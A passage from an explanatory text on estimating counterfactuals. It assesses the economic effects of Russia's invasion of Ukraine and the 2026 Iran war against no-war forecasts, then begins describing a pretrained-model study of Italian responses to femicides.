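Derindere Köseoğlu, Adıgüzel Mercangöz and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the Russian-Ukraine war on the stock market*, forecast how the Moscow Exchange index would have moved without the war. They estimate that the war lowered it by 51%. The index quickly fell below the forecast, and the gap narrowed once trading resumed after a suspension.

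A large fall is beyond reasonable doubt. If the index were a random walk with a daily standard deviation of 2%, its standard deviation after 60 trading days would be about 15%, and a 95% interval would extend roughly 30% either side of the starting value. The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on the controls.

A control helps to forecast Moscow share prices if the same forces drive both, but those links also let the war affect the control. Moscow's weather was unaffected by the war but would predict very little about share prices. The oil price is an obvious candidate because Russia exports oil, but the war raised it. Foreign share prices are another, but the war lowered them. Ferrández-Serrano and Angosto-Fernández (2023), in *A Russian carol*, studied stock markets worldwide and found that reactions were concentrated around the day of the invasion and that the use of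 Russian gas was among the things that mattered to investors.

The table shows how a contaminated control changes the estimate. It uses invented coefficients and assumes that the index stood at 50 but would have stood at 100 without the war.

| Control | Change caused by the war | Coefficient | No-war forecast | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaffected series | 0 | any | 100 | −50% |
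| Oil price | +35% | 0.4 | 114 | −56% |
| Foreign shares | −10% | 1 | 90 | −44% |

The errors have opposite signs, so using both controls might cancel some of the bias, but only by luck. The program's intervals don't account for this bias, because the model assumes that the event did not affect the controls. Correcting a control would require knowing how the war affected it, which would take another no-war forecast.

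The visible build-up to the war causes a different error. News services reported unusual Russian troop movements in late October 2021, and the United States evacuated embassy families from Kyiv on 23 January. Neely found that oil and palladium prices rose from December and that Ukraine's currency lost about 10% from the start of November to the invasion. Prices still moved sharply when the fighting began, so markets had only partly expected the war.

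Suppose shares were worth 100 without a war and 50 with one, and investors saw a 30% chance of war. If they wanted no extra return for risk, the price before the invasion would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. A forecast that starts from 85 would put the war's effect at −41% instead of −50%. Starting the forecast in October would avoid this but make it four months longer.

The market's closure also affects the result. Share trading in Moscow stopped within days of the invasion and resumed about a month later. During that month, the United States, Canada and the European Union froze access to the Russian foreign reserves held in their institutions, and several Russian banks lost access to the SWIFT payment-messaging system. Moscow share prices therefore don't show the immediate reaction. Carrying the last price forward fills the missing month with invented observations. Leaving the month out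 avoids this, but the average then omits a period when the shares may have been worth least.

According to CEPA, an American think tank, foreign investors had once done most of the trading in Russian shares but then left en masse. After the market reopened, the index therefore no longer measured what a broad set of investors would pay for Russian companies. Comparing it with the forecast requires the index to mean the same thing before and after the invasion, so its return towards the forecast is weak evidence that the damage was fading.

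A cumulative effect makes little sense here either. Brodersen and colleagues explain that daily effects can be added up for a flow, such as sales, but not for a stock, such as the number of subscribers. A share index is like a stock. If it is 50 points below its no-war path for twenty days, the average gap of 50 points is meaningful, but the index has not lost 1,000 points.

### Deleting the war from the record

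Most no-war estimates for inflation and national output come from structural vector autoregressions. A vector autoregression forecasts several series together, each from the recent values of all of them. In any quarter its errors are a mixture. If the oil price is unexpectedly high, war may have threatened supply, or factories may have bought more fuel. The structural part of the method separates the errors into distinct shocks:

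errors(t) = B · shocks(t)

Many versions of the matrix B fit the data equally well, and each divides the same errors differently, so the economist has to add restrictions. Sign restrictions keep only the versions in which, for example, a war shock raises the oil price and lowers output. Narrative restrictions keep only those in which the war shock was positive when certain wars began.

Once the shocks are separated, the model can express history as the sum of their lasting effects. Let R(k) be the response of a series k quarters after a war shock of size 1. The no-war scenario takes the observed series and removes the war's contribution:

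no-war value(t) = y(t) − [R(0)·war(t) + R(1)·war(t−1) + …]

The sum starts in the first quarter in which the economist sets the war shocks to zero. Unlike a forecast made before the invasion, this scenario includes everything else that happened afterwards.

For example, suppose inflation is normally 2% and half of any deviation carries over to the next quarter. Inflation is 4% when a war begins. The war adds a shock of 1 point in each of the first two quarters, and shortages unrelated to the war add 1 point in the first and third.

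| Quarter | Observed inflation | Frozen forecast | Gap | War shocks removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.75 |

The frozen forecast attributes the shortages to the war. Removing the war shocks gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that the model classified the shocks correctly. If it misclassified the first quarter's shortage as a war shock, its estimates would be 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The method replaces forecast error with classification error, and nobody can observe the true classification either.

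Forecasters can also estimate a war's effect by using a forecast they published before it as the no-war scenario, as NIESR's *Re-evaluating the Economic Costs of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* does. Such a forecast does not include anything learned after it was published.

### Five economies near the fighting

*Macroeconomic Consequences of the War in Ukraine*, by Daianu, Grosu and colleagues, applies this method to Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. It measures the war with Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello's geopolitical risk index, which is based on the share of newspaper articles that mention wars, terrorism and international tensions. Hungary and Poland have their own versions of the index, and the paper uses the Polish one for the other three countries.

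The model also includes oil and gas prices, American output and prices, and each country's output, prices, business and consumer confidence, exchange rate and interest rate. Global variables can affect the national ones, but not vice versa. Daianu and colleagues removed the war shocks for the period from the last quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022. The table shows the war's estimated effect by the end of 2022, with 68% intervals.

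| Country | Effect on consumer prices | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | +0.45% (−0.73 to +2.69) | −0.84% (−2.51 to +0.16) |
| Czechia | +0.85% (−0.46 to +3.27) | −0.83% (−3.08 to +0.43) |
| Hungary | +0.59% (−0.48 to +2.69) | −0.79% (−2.83 to +0.62) |
| Poland | +0.71% (−0.12 to +2.83) | −0.87% (−2.76 to +0.29) |
| Romania | +0.67% (−0.47 to +3.10) | −1.55% (−4.68 to +0.17) |

Every interval includes zero, and 95% intervals would be wider still.

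The paper's summary gives percentage points of inflation and of GDP, but its table reports percentage differences in levels. This matters little for inflation. If prices rose by 15% over the year and would have ended 0.85% lower without the war, inflation would have been 14%, a difference of about 1 point. The GDP figures are easier to misread. Romania's output was an estimated 1.55% lower by the end of 2022 than it would have been without the war, which doesn't mean that the war took 1.55 points off growth every year.

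Daianu and colleagues also attribute almost a quarter of the rise in inflation to the invasion, which doesn't fit their central estimates. Inflation in these countries rose from at most 4% in 2021 to between 12% and 15.3% in 2022, an increase of at least 8 points. Their central estimates of 0.45 to 0.85 points are at most about a tenth of that increase. A quarter would be at least 2 points, towards the far end of their intervals.

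The estimated fall in output is partly an assumption. Daianu and colleagues first used a simpler scheme, in which surprises affect the variables in a fixed order within each quarter, starting with war news. For Romania, output and confidence rose after a war shock under this scheme, and gas prices did not change significantly. They found this counterintuitive and switched to sign restrictions, which require a war shock to raise oil and gas prices and lower GDP in the same quarter. This assumption is defensible, but it means the results aren't evidence that the war reduced output at first. Daianu and colleagues left consumer prices unrestricted, so the estimated rise in those prices is more of a finding, though the required jump in energy prices makes it likely.

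### How one team's estimate changed

Bruhin, Scheufele and Stucki (2023), in *The economic impact of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on European countries*, used the same approach for Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Switzerland. Their data went further back, to 1973, which let them use narrative restrictions. These required the war shock to be positive at the start of the Yom Kippur War, the Middle East conflicts of the 1980s, the Gulf War, the Iraq War and the war in Ukraine. They chose these conflicts because each came with disrupted energy supplies or fears of disruption.

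They have since revised the study several times. The table shows the range of central estimates across countries in each version.

| Version | Date of estimate | Prices without the war | GDP without the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2023 | End of 2022 | 0.2% to 0.4% lower | 0.1% to 0.7% higher |
| Conference poster, December 2023 | End of 2022 | 0.3% to 0.6% lower | 0.3% lower to 0.7% higher |
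| Policy brief, August 2024 | End of 2022 | Inflation 0.7 to 2.4 points lower | 0.3% to 1.8% higher |
| Journal article, September 2026 | End of 2023 | 2.3% to 5.8% lower | 1.4% to 2.4% higher |

The journal article, *The Economic Impact of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine on European Countries* (2026), omits Switzerland and covers an extra year. Some of its larger figures may therefore reflect effects that really did grow over time, as the first version had predicted. The other three versions all estimate effects for the same quarter. The 2023 working paper estimates that German GDP would have been 0.7% higher without the war. The December 2023 poster by Bruhin and colleagues puts the difference at 0.00%, with a 50% chance that it lay between −1.01% and +1.18%.

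The large increase in the inflation estimate came with a broader definition of the war shock. The first model's shock was global, but European gas prices at times reached four times their level of early February 2022, while American prices only doubled. In the policy brief, Bruhin, Scheufele and Stucki (2024) added a separate energy shock for each country, assumed that all five countries had one when the war began, and then removed both the global and the energy shocks. This reflects Europe's dependence on Russian gas more realistically, but it also counts any other energy shock in those months as part of the war, such as an unrelated failure at several power stations.

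The restrictions also changed in other ways, so the energy shock can't explain every difference. The intervals don't include uncertainty about which restrictions to use, and changing the restrictions moved some estimates more than the intervals suggest was likely. For Germany, the 2023 working paper gives a 50% probability that prices would have been between 0.15% and 0.6% lower without the war, while the lowest figure for any country in the 2024 brief is 0.7 points.

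Daianu and colleagues conclude that the war generally hurt Central and Eastern Europe more than the west, but they compare their results with the 2023 working paper. When their results are compared with the 2024 figures instead, the GDP estimates for the two regions overlap and the western inflation estimates are mostly higher. *Economic Knock-On Effects of Russia's Geopolitical Risk on Advanced Economies*, by Blagov, Dirks and a colleague, does support their conclusion for output. It modelled many countries together and found that Eastern European and Baltic economies were particularly affected, and that part of the effect did not come from fossil fuel prices.

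A regression with fewer assumptions about shocks gives a larger figure for Germany. *Assessing Impact of the Russia–Ukraine War on Germany's Economic Growth* (Papanikos, 2026) estimates that the war has reduced German growth by 1.5 to 1.6 points a year since 2022, after allowing for conditions across the eurozone. Over two years, that is about 3% of GDP, above the journal article's range. The war also slowed the eurozone, making it another contaminated control, so the estimate leaves out any loss that Germany shared with its neighbours. Because the effect is measured as a lasting drop from 2022, it also includes the effect of any other German economic problem that began around then.

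### Inflation was already rising

Prices were climbing well before the invasion, as economies recovered from the pandemic. A forecast from 2021 data could assume that the rise would continue or that it would fade, and as with California's cigarette sales, this choice could determine the estimated effect of the invasion.

*(Stage-Based) Identifying the Impact of War on Inflation* (Brochado, 2024) uses the fact that countries were at different stages of the same rise in inflation when the war began. Suppose inflation in one country was 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6% in the five months before the invasion. A second country followed the same path two months later, so its inflation had reached 4% when the war began. Without the war, its inflation should have been 5% and then 6% in the next two months. If it was actually 6.5% and then 8%, the estimated effects are 1.5 and 2 percentage points. Because the first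 country's pre-war inflation provides the second country's no-war forecast, the method doesn't need a country unaffected by the war.

Real paths do not match this closely, so the method stretches and shifts one curve until it fits the other over the pre-war months. It then assumes that the same adjustment would have kept working without the war. Brochado estimates that the war raised inflation by roughly 1 to 2 points in German states, Brazilian regions, eurozone countries and American regions, but only the German and Brazilian estimates are statistically significant. In Europe, the war explains only part of the surge in inflation between 2021 and 2022.

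Caldara, Conlisk and colleagues (2026) found reasonably similar effects in *Do geopolitical risks raise or lower inflation?*, using a model of the world economy with monthly data starting in 1974. They estimate that the war shock of 2022 raised world inflation by about 1.2 points and lowered world GDP by about 1%. Agreement between such different methods gives some reassurance about the rough size of the effect.

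### Threats, sanctions and relief

These estimates also differ in which events they remove. Bruhin and colleagues describe their 2023 scenario as one in which Russia neither attacked nor threatened Ukraine, but they set the shocks to zero only from January 2022. Daianu and colleagues start in October 2021, the month of the first reports of troop movements. Bruhin and colleagues' no-war path therefore still includes the fear of war in late 2021, which Daianu and colleagues count as part of the war's effect.

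Sanctions, Russia's cuts to gas supplies, rearmament and the arrival of refugees were all consequences of the invasion, so a no-war path should contain none of them. The estimated effect then includes all of these responses. Estimating the cost of sanctions alone would require a path with the war but without the sanctions. Excess deaths, similarly, could not isolate the effect of lockdowns.

Government relief further complicates the definition of the war's effect. Suppose the war would have raised prices by 3%, but a cap on energy bills limited the rise to 2%. The effect is 2% if the cap counts as a consequence of the war and 3% if it does not. Vector autoregressions may include some policy responses in the war's effect and leave out others. The estimated response R(k) includes the usual reaction of interest rates to a war shock, so the no-war scenario removes that reaction. A measure with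 no precedent in the data may appear as an unrelated shock, and the scenario then keeps it, even though no government would have capped bills without the crisis.

Bruhin and colleagues regard their estimates of the local energy effect as probably a lower bound because of the caps. That is right for the effect the war would have had without relief, but an estimate of its effect on the prices people actually paid should include the caps.

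### What an average over many wars can tell

A different approach is to study many wars and accept that the forecast for each may be poor. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in the IMF working paper *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, assembled data on 194 countries from 1946 to 2024, including 170 outbreaks of conflict. They used local projections with difference-in-differences. In its basic form, this runs a separate regression for each horizon h:

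y(i, t+h) − y(i, t−1) = a(t) + b(h)·onset(i, t) + error

Here y(i, t) is the logarithm of output in country i, and onset is 1 if a conflict begins there in year t. The term a(t) is the change over the same years in countries without a new conflict, so b(h) is the average extra change h years after an outbreak. Balima and colleagues find that conflicts typically reduce output more than banking, currency and debt crises or severe natural disasters do, and that recovery is slow even when peace lasts.

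Unrelated errors tend to cancel across 170 outbreaks, so the average is much more reliable than any single case for judging whether wars usually damage economies, and for how long. It is far less informative about a particular war. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 170 independent cases would have a standard error of only about 0.8 points, but the effect of one war could easily differ from that average by 20 points.

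*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 years of data from 60 countries and finds that a war of average intensity lowers output by close to 10% in the country where it is fought. Daianu and colleagues report that Ukraine's GDP in 2023 was 74% of its 2021 level. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, the war lowered Ukraine's 2023 GDP by about 30%, three times the average.

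An average over countries at war also doesn't apply to Germany or Romania, which suffered through energy and trade. The regression above would even subtract some of that damage from the war's estimated effect. If a war lowered output by 1% in every country at peace, a(t) would include the fall, and the estimated loss for the country at war would be 1 point too small. One small civil war would hardly bias the comparison, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have biased it.

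An economist can limit the average to past wars that resemble the current one. Bruhin and colleagues did this because, in their data, oil prices fell after a typical rise in geopolitical risk, which might come from the Falklands War or the attacks of 11 September 2001. They kept only conflicts that threatened energy supplies, which made the comparison more relevant but left just four earlier episodes, all centred on the Middle East. Those wars threatened the supply of oil, which tankers can bring from elsewhere, whereas much of Europe's Russian gas came through pipelines that could not be replaced quickly.

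## The Iran war of 2026: outcomes against forecasts published beforehand

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Less oil and natural gas then passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and energy prices rose around the world. Economists had no unaffected economy to use as a comparison, as was also the case after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But official forecasters had published forecasts for 2026 weeks before the war. An analyst can use one of those forecasts as an estimate of what would have happened without the war, then subtract it from the actual outcome to estimate the war's effect, without fitting a model.

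### A forecast that nobody can adjust afterwards

Analysts of California's cigarette sales already knew the outcome when they chose a model, and choosing a different one could change the estimated effect from a fall to a rise. Nobody can adjust a forecast this way if it was published before the event.

The analyst still chooses which forecast to use, and that choice affects the estimate. In March 2026 the OECD, a research and policy group based in Paris, raised its forecast of American inflation for the year by 1.2 points to 4.2%, according to Axios' *Iran war will jolt U.S. inflation, new analysis finds* (2026), so its December forecast was 3.0%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares nonpartisan economic and budget estimates for Congress, had forecast 2.7%. Whatever inflation turns out to be, the war's estimated effect will be 0.3 points higher using CBO's forecast than using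 the OECD's earlier one, though the two may not define annual inflation in the same way. Analysts can name their forecast before the outcome is known, so that they can't choose one to suit the result.

The information in a published forecast is also older than its publication date. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) appeared in February, but it uses economic data up to 3 December 2025 and trade policy as of 20 November. Its economic data therefore end about 12 weeks before the war, and the effects of any news from those weeks become part of the forecast error.

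Official forecasts also rest on assumptions. CBO's full February report (2026) projects what would happen if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same, which is not always the most likely outcome. The analyst also needs the original version of the forecast, because CBO reposted the report with corrections on 24 March, more than three weeks into the war.

### Three different subtractions

CBO set out the war's costs in a letter of 15 September 2026, which Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026) quotes at length. The letter uses the PCE (personal consumption expenditures) price index, which covers the goods and services that households consume. This index rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026. CBO (2026) had forecast 2.8% for that quarter in its January report, which has the same December cut-off date as the February one.

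It is easy to quote any of the following figures as "the effect of the war", but each measures something different.

| Quantity | CBO's figures | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus old forecast | 5.3 − 2.8 = 2.5 points, second quarter of 2026 | The war's effect and every other surprise since December |
| New forecast minus old forecast | 0.5 points, year to the first quarter of 2027 | The war's expected effect and all other news, with no outcome yet |
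| Part attributed to energy prices | 2.3 points, second quarter of 2026 | Only the direct effect of dearer energy |

Only the first is an effect estimated by subtracting a counterfactual forecast from an observed value. CBO attributes the 0.5 points to higher energy prices, but a revision since February also reflects anything else CBO has learned in that time.

The 2.3 points come from CBO's own analysis of what drove prices. They leave out the slower effect on other goods, such as a sofa that costs more because diesel for the delivery lorry does. CBO therefore expects core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to stay high for longer. Its core forecast for the year to early 2027 is 0.3 points above the one it made in February.

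The 0.2 points left after subtracting 2.3 from 2.5 combine the war's indirect effects with unrelated surprises, so the subtraction does not show that 0.2 points came from causes other than the war. The indirect effects and the surprises may also have opposite signs. If more expensive transport added 0.5 points and an unrelated change subtracted 0.3, the remainder would still be 0.2. Rounding alone means that the difference could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35.

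The figures also use different units. The 2.3 points are a difference in annual rates, which show how much prices would rise if they kept rising at the quarter's pace for a whole year. During the second quarter itself, prices rose by about 1.3%, roughly 0.6% more than CBO had forecast. The 0.5 points cover a full year's price rise. Both figures mainly reflect the same jump in prices, so the smaller one doesn't mean that most of the effect will have disappeared by early 2027. CBO's revision implies that falling energy prices and higher core inflation will roughly cancel out over the three quarters after the second.

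Both comparisons start from the first quarter of 2026, which already includes a month of war. Suppose the war raised prices in March by 0.6%. The average for the quarter would be 0.2% higher, and any growth rate measured from that quarter would leave out this rise. The war's effect on the price level in early 2027 would then be about 0.7% rather than 0.5%.

### What else changed after the forecast

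The February forecast could only isolate the war's effect if nothing else had surprised CBO. Several other things did change:

- In February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. Trump brought in new ones under other laws, but CBO expected customs revenue in 2026 to be about $250 billion below its earlier projection, according to Inland News Today's *Deficit will be $200B more than initially anticipated* (2026).
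- The government had refunded about $100 billion of the old tariffs by 31 July.
- The OECD also pointed to strong technology investment and economic momentum carried over from 2025.

CBO had expected tariffs to keep inflation high in 2026. If lower tariffs would have reduced second-quarter inflation by 0.3 points even without the war, the no-war figure would be 2.5% instead of 2.8%, and the gap between actual and no-war inflation would be 2.8 points instead of 2.5. Stronger demand from technology investment could have raised the no-war figure. The OECD's increase of 1.2 points likewise combines the effects of the war and lower tariffs.

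If the Federal Reserve kept interest rates higher because of higher oil prices, or Congress suspended the petrol tax, those decisions would be part of the war's effect. An analyst should therefore update the old forecast for the tariff ruling but not for these decisions.

Updating the forecast requires further estimates. Econbrowser's *Why the February CBO Baseline Debt Will Be Off* adjusts CBO's debt forecast for the tariff ruling, refunds, higher interest rates and military spending, and assumes that the war costs about $1 billion a day. CBO later put the cost at $38 billion up to 1 August, or about $250 million a day. The average is lower because the intense fighting lasted little more than a month.

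### The upgrade the IMF never published

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made this kind of update for world growth. Its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, gave a forecast that included the war and the forecast the IMF would have made on its pre-war assumptions. GDN Online (2026) gives the figure from the July update.

| Forecast of world growth in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|
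| Published in January, before the war | 3.3% |
| Calculated in April on pre-war assumptions | 3.4% |
| Published in April, including the war | 3.1% |
| Published in July, including the war | 3.0% |

The war appears to have lowered growth by 0.2 percentage points measured against the January forecast, and by 0.3 points measured against the updated one. Using the January forecast understates the estimated effect by a third because it was made before good economic data and lower tariffs improved the outlook.

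The updated figure is more relevant but harder to trust completely, because the IMF calculated it after the war had begun. It is still believable, since Axios' *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the OECD had also planned to raise its forecasts but dropped the plan because of the war. Institutions could remove the doubt by keeping dated copies of their unpublished drafts.

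By July the gap from the pre-war figure had grown to 0.4 points, but this probably understates the war's effect. Cyprus Mail's *IMF lowers global growth outlook due to war in Iran* (2026) reports the IMF's explanation that demand linked to artificial intelligence had partly offset the damage. If the IMF had not expected some of that demand in April, its July forecast without the war would have been above 3.4%.

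The IMF also raised its growth forecast for 2027, from 3.2% to 3.4%. Even so, with growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, world output in 2027 would still be about 0.1% lower than the January forecasts implied. An economy recovering from a bad year grows quickly because it starts from a lower level.

All these comparisons depend on a forecast of how the war would go. The April forecast assumed that disruption would fade by the middle of 2026. The IMF's adverse scenario, with larger and longer-lasting rises in energy prices, put growth at 2.5%, and its severe scenario put it at about 2%. Compared with the no-war forecast of 3.4%, the estimated loss in 2026 is 0.3 points in the April forecast, 0.9 in the adverse scenario and about 1.4 in the severe one. Once actual growth is known, the only uncertainty left is what growth would have been without the war.

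### How wrong official forecasts usually are

An estimated effect means little unless compared with the forecaster's usual errors. In its February slides, CBO gave a two-thirds chance that PCE inflation in 2026 would be between 1.7% and 3.7%, about 1 percentage point either side of the central forecast. The range for economic growth was 0.5% to 3.9%.

For longer forecasts, CBO (2023) compared its past projections with what happened. The table shows its errors, in percentage points, in forecasting two-year averages.

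| American series | Average size of error | Root mean square error | Width of the middle two-thirds of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation, 1981–2021 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Growth of real output, 1980–2021 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills, 1981–2021 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The root mean square error squares each error before averaging, so a few very large misses can dominate it. The last column leaves out the largest sixth of errors at each end. For inflation, the typical range in that column is about 0.8 points either side, compared with 1.1 for the root mean square error.

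An analyst needs to know how large the errors are in years without a war or similar shock, but CBO's record does not separate those years. It includes the pandemic, and CBO names changes in oil prices as a source of its inflation errors. Some of those errors may be effects of earlier events much like the Iran war, so the error in ordinary years is probably smaller than 1.1 points. The narrower range of 0.8 points is a reasonable substitute. Removing years with large errors by hand would reduce the figure further, but it could make the forecast look more reliable than it is, as happens when analysts mark every bad month in a training window as a special case.

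Suppose inflation in the year to early 2027 turns out to be 0.5 points above the February forecast. A miss of that size would be unremarkable even without a war. With a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for the war's effect would run from about −1.5 to +2.5 points.

The second-quarter gap of 2.5 points is more unusual, but a single quarter is harder to forecast than a year. A standard error of 1 point for the year implies a standard error for one quarter's annual rate of about 2 points if the four quarterly errors are independent, and 1 point if they are all equal. The gap is therefore between 1.25 and 2.5 standard errors. CBO traced nearly all of the gap to energy, the group of prices that a blocked oil route should affect first, and this is stronger evidence than the gap's size.

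The usual errors are too large a yardstick for a revised forecast, because the old forecast's error has two parts:

outcome − old forecast = (new forecast − old forecast) + (outcome − new forecast)

If forecasters use information well, the revision and the updated forecast's error are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the old forecast's error. If the old forecast has a standard error of 1 point and the updated one has 0.8, the typical revision is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6 points. CBO's revision of 0.5 points would then be ordinary, so its size is not evidence that the war caused it.

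Some forecasts also miss in a consistent direction. CBO's forecasts of the 3-month interest rate were 0.5 percentage points too high on average, during decades when rates were mostly falling. Xinhua's *Iran war costs U.S. 38 bln USD, says U.S. Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports that in September CBO expected this rate to be nearly 0.2 points higher in 2026 than it had estimated in February. If the old bias continued and the war added 0.2 points, the outcome would be 0.3 points below the February forecast, and subtracting the forecast from the outcome would wrongly suggest that the war had lowered interest rates.

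Using several forecasters doesn't solve the problem. The average of about 50 private forecasts had the same root mean square error for inflation as CBO's forecasts, 1.1 percentage points. CBO found that its large errors tended to coincide with other forecasters' because they all faced the same surprises. Agreement among the IMF, the OECD and CBO about what would have happened without the war is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

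### Forecasts before and after Russia's attacks

*Macroeconomic Expectations in a War* (Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan, 2025) had already used published forecasts to estimate the cost of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and compared it with Russia's annexation of Crimea and partial occupation of the Donbas in 2014. Its data come from Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters and cover 29 countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

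They measured how much forecasters revised their GDP forecasts after the 2022 invasion. The paths with and without the war are both forecasts, so the estimated effect is the new forecast minus the old one. An estimate is therefore possible within weeks, long before reliable national accounts exist.

The surveys ask about calendar years, so less of the current year remains to be forecast in each later month. To compare surveys from different months, Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan took a weighted average of the forecasts for the current year and the next. In April, for example, the current year gets nine-twelfths of the weight and the next year three-twelfths.

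The long-term surveys cover the current year and the five that follow. A change in the growth forecast for one year can produce a very large total change in forecast output over those six years. Suppose forecasters expected an economy of 100 to grow by 3% a year, and now expect it to shrink by 30% in the first year and then grow by 3% a year. Output is 33 below the old path in the first year, 34 in the second and so on. Over six years the gaps add up to about 213% of the starting GDP.

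The forecasts made shortly after the invasion implied that Ukraine would lose 193% of its 2021 GDP over six years, an average of about 32% a year, and that Russia would lose 92%, or about 15% a year. The projected loss for the whole region was $2.44 trillion. Forecasters lowered their projections more for countries nearer the fighting, and they expected lower output and higher inflation.

Ukraine's early figure looks plausible so far. Its output in 2023 was about three-quarters of the 2021 level. If output had grown 3% a year from 2021 instead, it would have been higher by roughly 31% of 2021 GDP. That gap depends on the assumed growth rate, and the comparison doesn't cover later years.

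Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan think the totals are probably too low, perhaps because forecasters did not expect a long war. Their analysis of 2014 and other estimates of the war's cost support this view. After the 2014 attack, Ukraine's GDP shrank by almost 20% during a series of economic crises. They also cite an estimate by Havlik and colleagues that the occupation of the Donbas cost at least $21.7 billion.

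An estimate made in 2022 therefore reflects what forecasters believed then. As the fighting became a war of attrition, heavy military spending seemed to affect these economies more than the initial disruption had. An analyst can now replace the 2022 forecasts for the war years with actual output.

### Tallies of cost

Many of the best-known figures for the Iran war are sums of items, such as missiles fired and aircraft lost, and involve no forecast of what would have happened without the war. CBO's $38 billion is one example. Popli (2026), in *Iran War Has Cost U.S. Nearly $40 Billion and Fueled Inflation*, compares it with the $37.5 billion figure that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Congress in July and the $33.4 billion that the Defense Department's inspector general estimated for the period up to 30 June.

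Estimates of the war's cost differ mainly in what they include. CBO left out repairs to American bases because the Defense Department had not supplied the value of the damage and it was unclear how much the department planned to repair or rebuild. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes base damage and puts the cost at about $40 billion, with a range of $34 billion to $42 billion. A *Letter to CBO* (2026) from Senator Kelly's office cites public reports of $40 billion to $50 billion, including the cost of rebuilding bases and replacing destroyed equipment.

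Adding up the war's military costs still involves a judgement about what would have happened anyway. CBO excluded the forces' basic operating costs because the budget already covered them. This judgement is made item by item and doesn't require a forecast of the economy. The total is about 0.1% of American GDP, but that doesn't mean the war reduced GDP by 0.1%, since buying replacement missiles can even raise measured output.

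Tallies of the war's cost to households rely more on an unstated forecast. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, reports that Americans had paid over $68 billion extra for petrol and diesel by 14 July, or more than $500 per household. It puts the price of a gallon of regular petrol at $3.86 on that date, against $2.98 on the day before the war. Attributing the full 88-cent rise to the war assumes that the price would otherwise have stayed at $2.98 until July. If summer driving would have raised it to $3.20 anyway, the war added 66 cents. If fear of war had already pushed up the price in February, the war's full effect was larger than this.

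The Center for American Progress's *Trump's Iran War Has Increased Borrowing Costs by More Than $48 Billion* (2026) estimates that the war raised long-term interest rates by about 0.5 percentage points, and multiplies that increase by debts to get a cost of at least $48.1 billion in 2026. CBO's February forecast range for the 10-year Treasury rate was 3.5% to 4.8%, so a rise of 0.5 points could easily have happened without the war. If the war added only 0.2 points, the same calculation would give about $19 billion.

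## Public response to femicides: machine-learned and pretrained forecasters

Few series have published forecasts, as growth and inflation do, so researchers usually have to make their own. Machine learning lets them do this without choosing the shape of the trend by hand. The newest tools are pretrained models, which come already trained on a vast number of other prediction problems. Cerqua, Letta and colleagues (2026) used one in *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women* to estimate how Italians responded to widely publicised femicides (killings of women or girls because of their gender).

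The researchers wanted to know whether heavy coverage of femicides leads more people to seek help or provokes imitation. They counted news articles about each of 607 femicides between 2019 and 2024, and found that three cases accounted for 34% of the articles. The victims were Saman Abbas, killed by family members in 2021, and Giulia Tramontano and Giulia Cecchettin, killed by partners or former partners in May and November 2023.

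The study follows six monthly series from January 2017: calls to the national helpline; police reports of abuse, of stalking, and of sexual violence against women; all femicides; and killings by partners out of jealousy or possessiveness. A rise in police reports could mean more violence or more willingness to report it. Killings are much harder to hide, so the femicide counts help distinguish between these explanations.

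News of the killings reached the whole country, so there was no unaffected region to compare against. Other countries define and record such violence too differently to be used instead. Cerqua and colleagues therefore forecast each series from data recorded before the killing.

### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

A flexible model normally needs a lot of data. The researchers had only 82 months of data from before Cecchettin's death, and 69 remained usable after they calculated changes over the previous year. They wanted to use 50 predictors, far too many for an ordinary regression on 69 observations.

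They used TabPFN 3.0, a neural network for tables of data, which they say its developers pretrained on artificial prediction problems. Each problem is a table in which some rows include the answer and others do not, and training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the missing answers well. The weights then stay fixed. When a user supplies a new table, the network uses the completed rows to predict the missing answers in the others.

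A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose half of the artificial series wander, staying where the last shock left them, and the other half always return to 100. A new series stands at 90. The best forecast is 90 if it wanders and 100 if it returns. If its history is three times as likely for a wandering series as for a returning one, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 100 = 92.5. Training on many such problems, with far more than two types of series, pushes the network towards this kind of weighted average.

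Cerqua and colleagues turned each series into a table with one row per month. The target was the change from the previous month. The predictors included the previous twelve values, recent averages, the time of year, a marker for the pandemic, and the values of the other series six and twelve months earlier. November had its own marker because a yearly campaign against violence raises attention that month.

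The program hid all outcomes from the month of the killing onwards, then forecast six months recursively, as the bail reform models did. The forecasts used values of the other series from six months earlier, so even for the sixth month those values came from before the killing.

### More calls, but no clear change in killings
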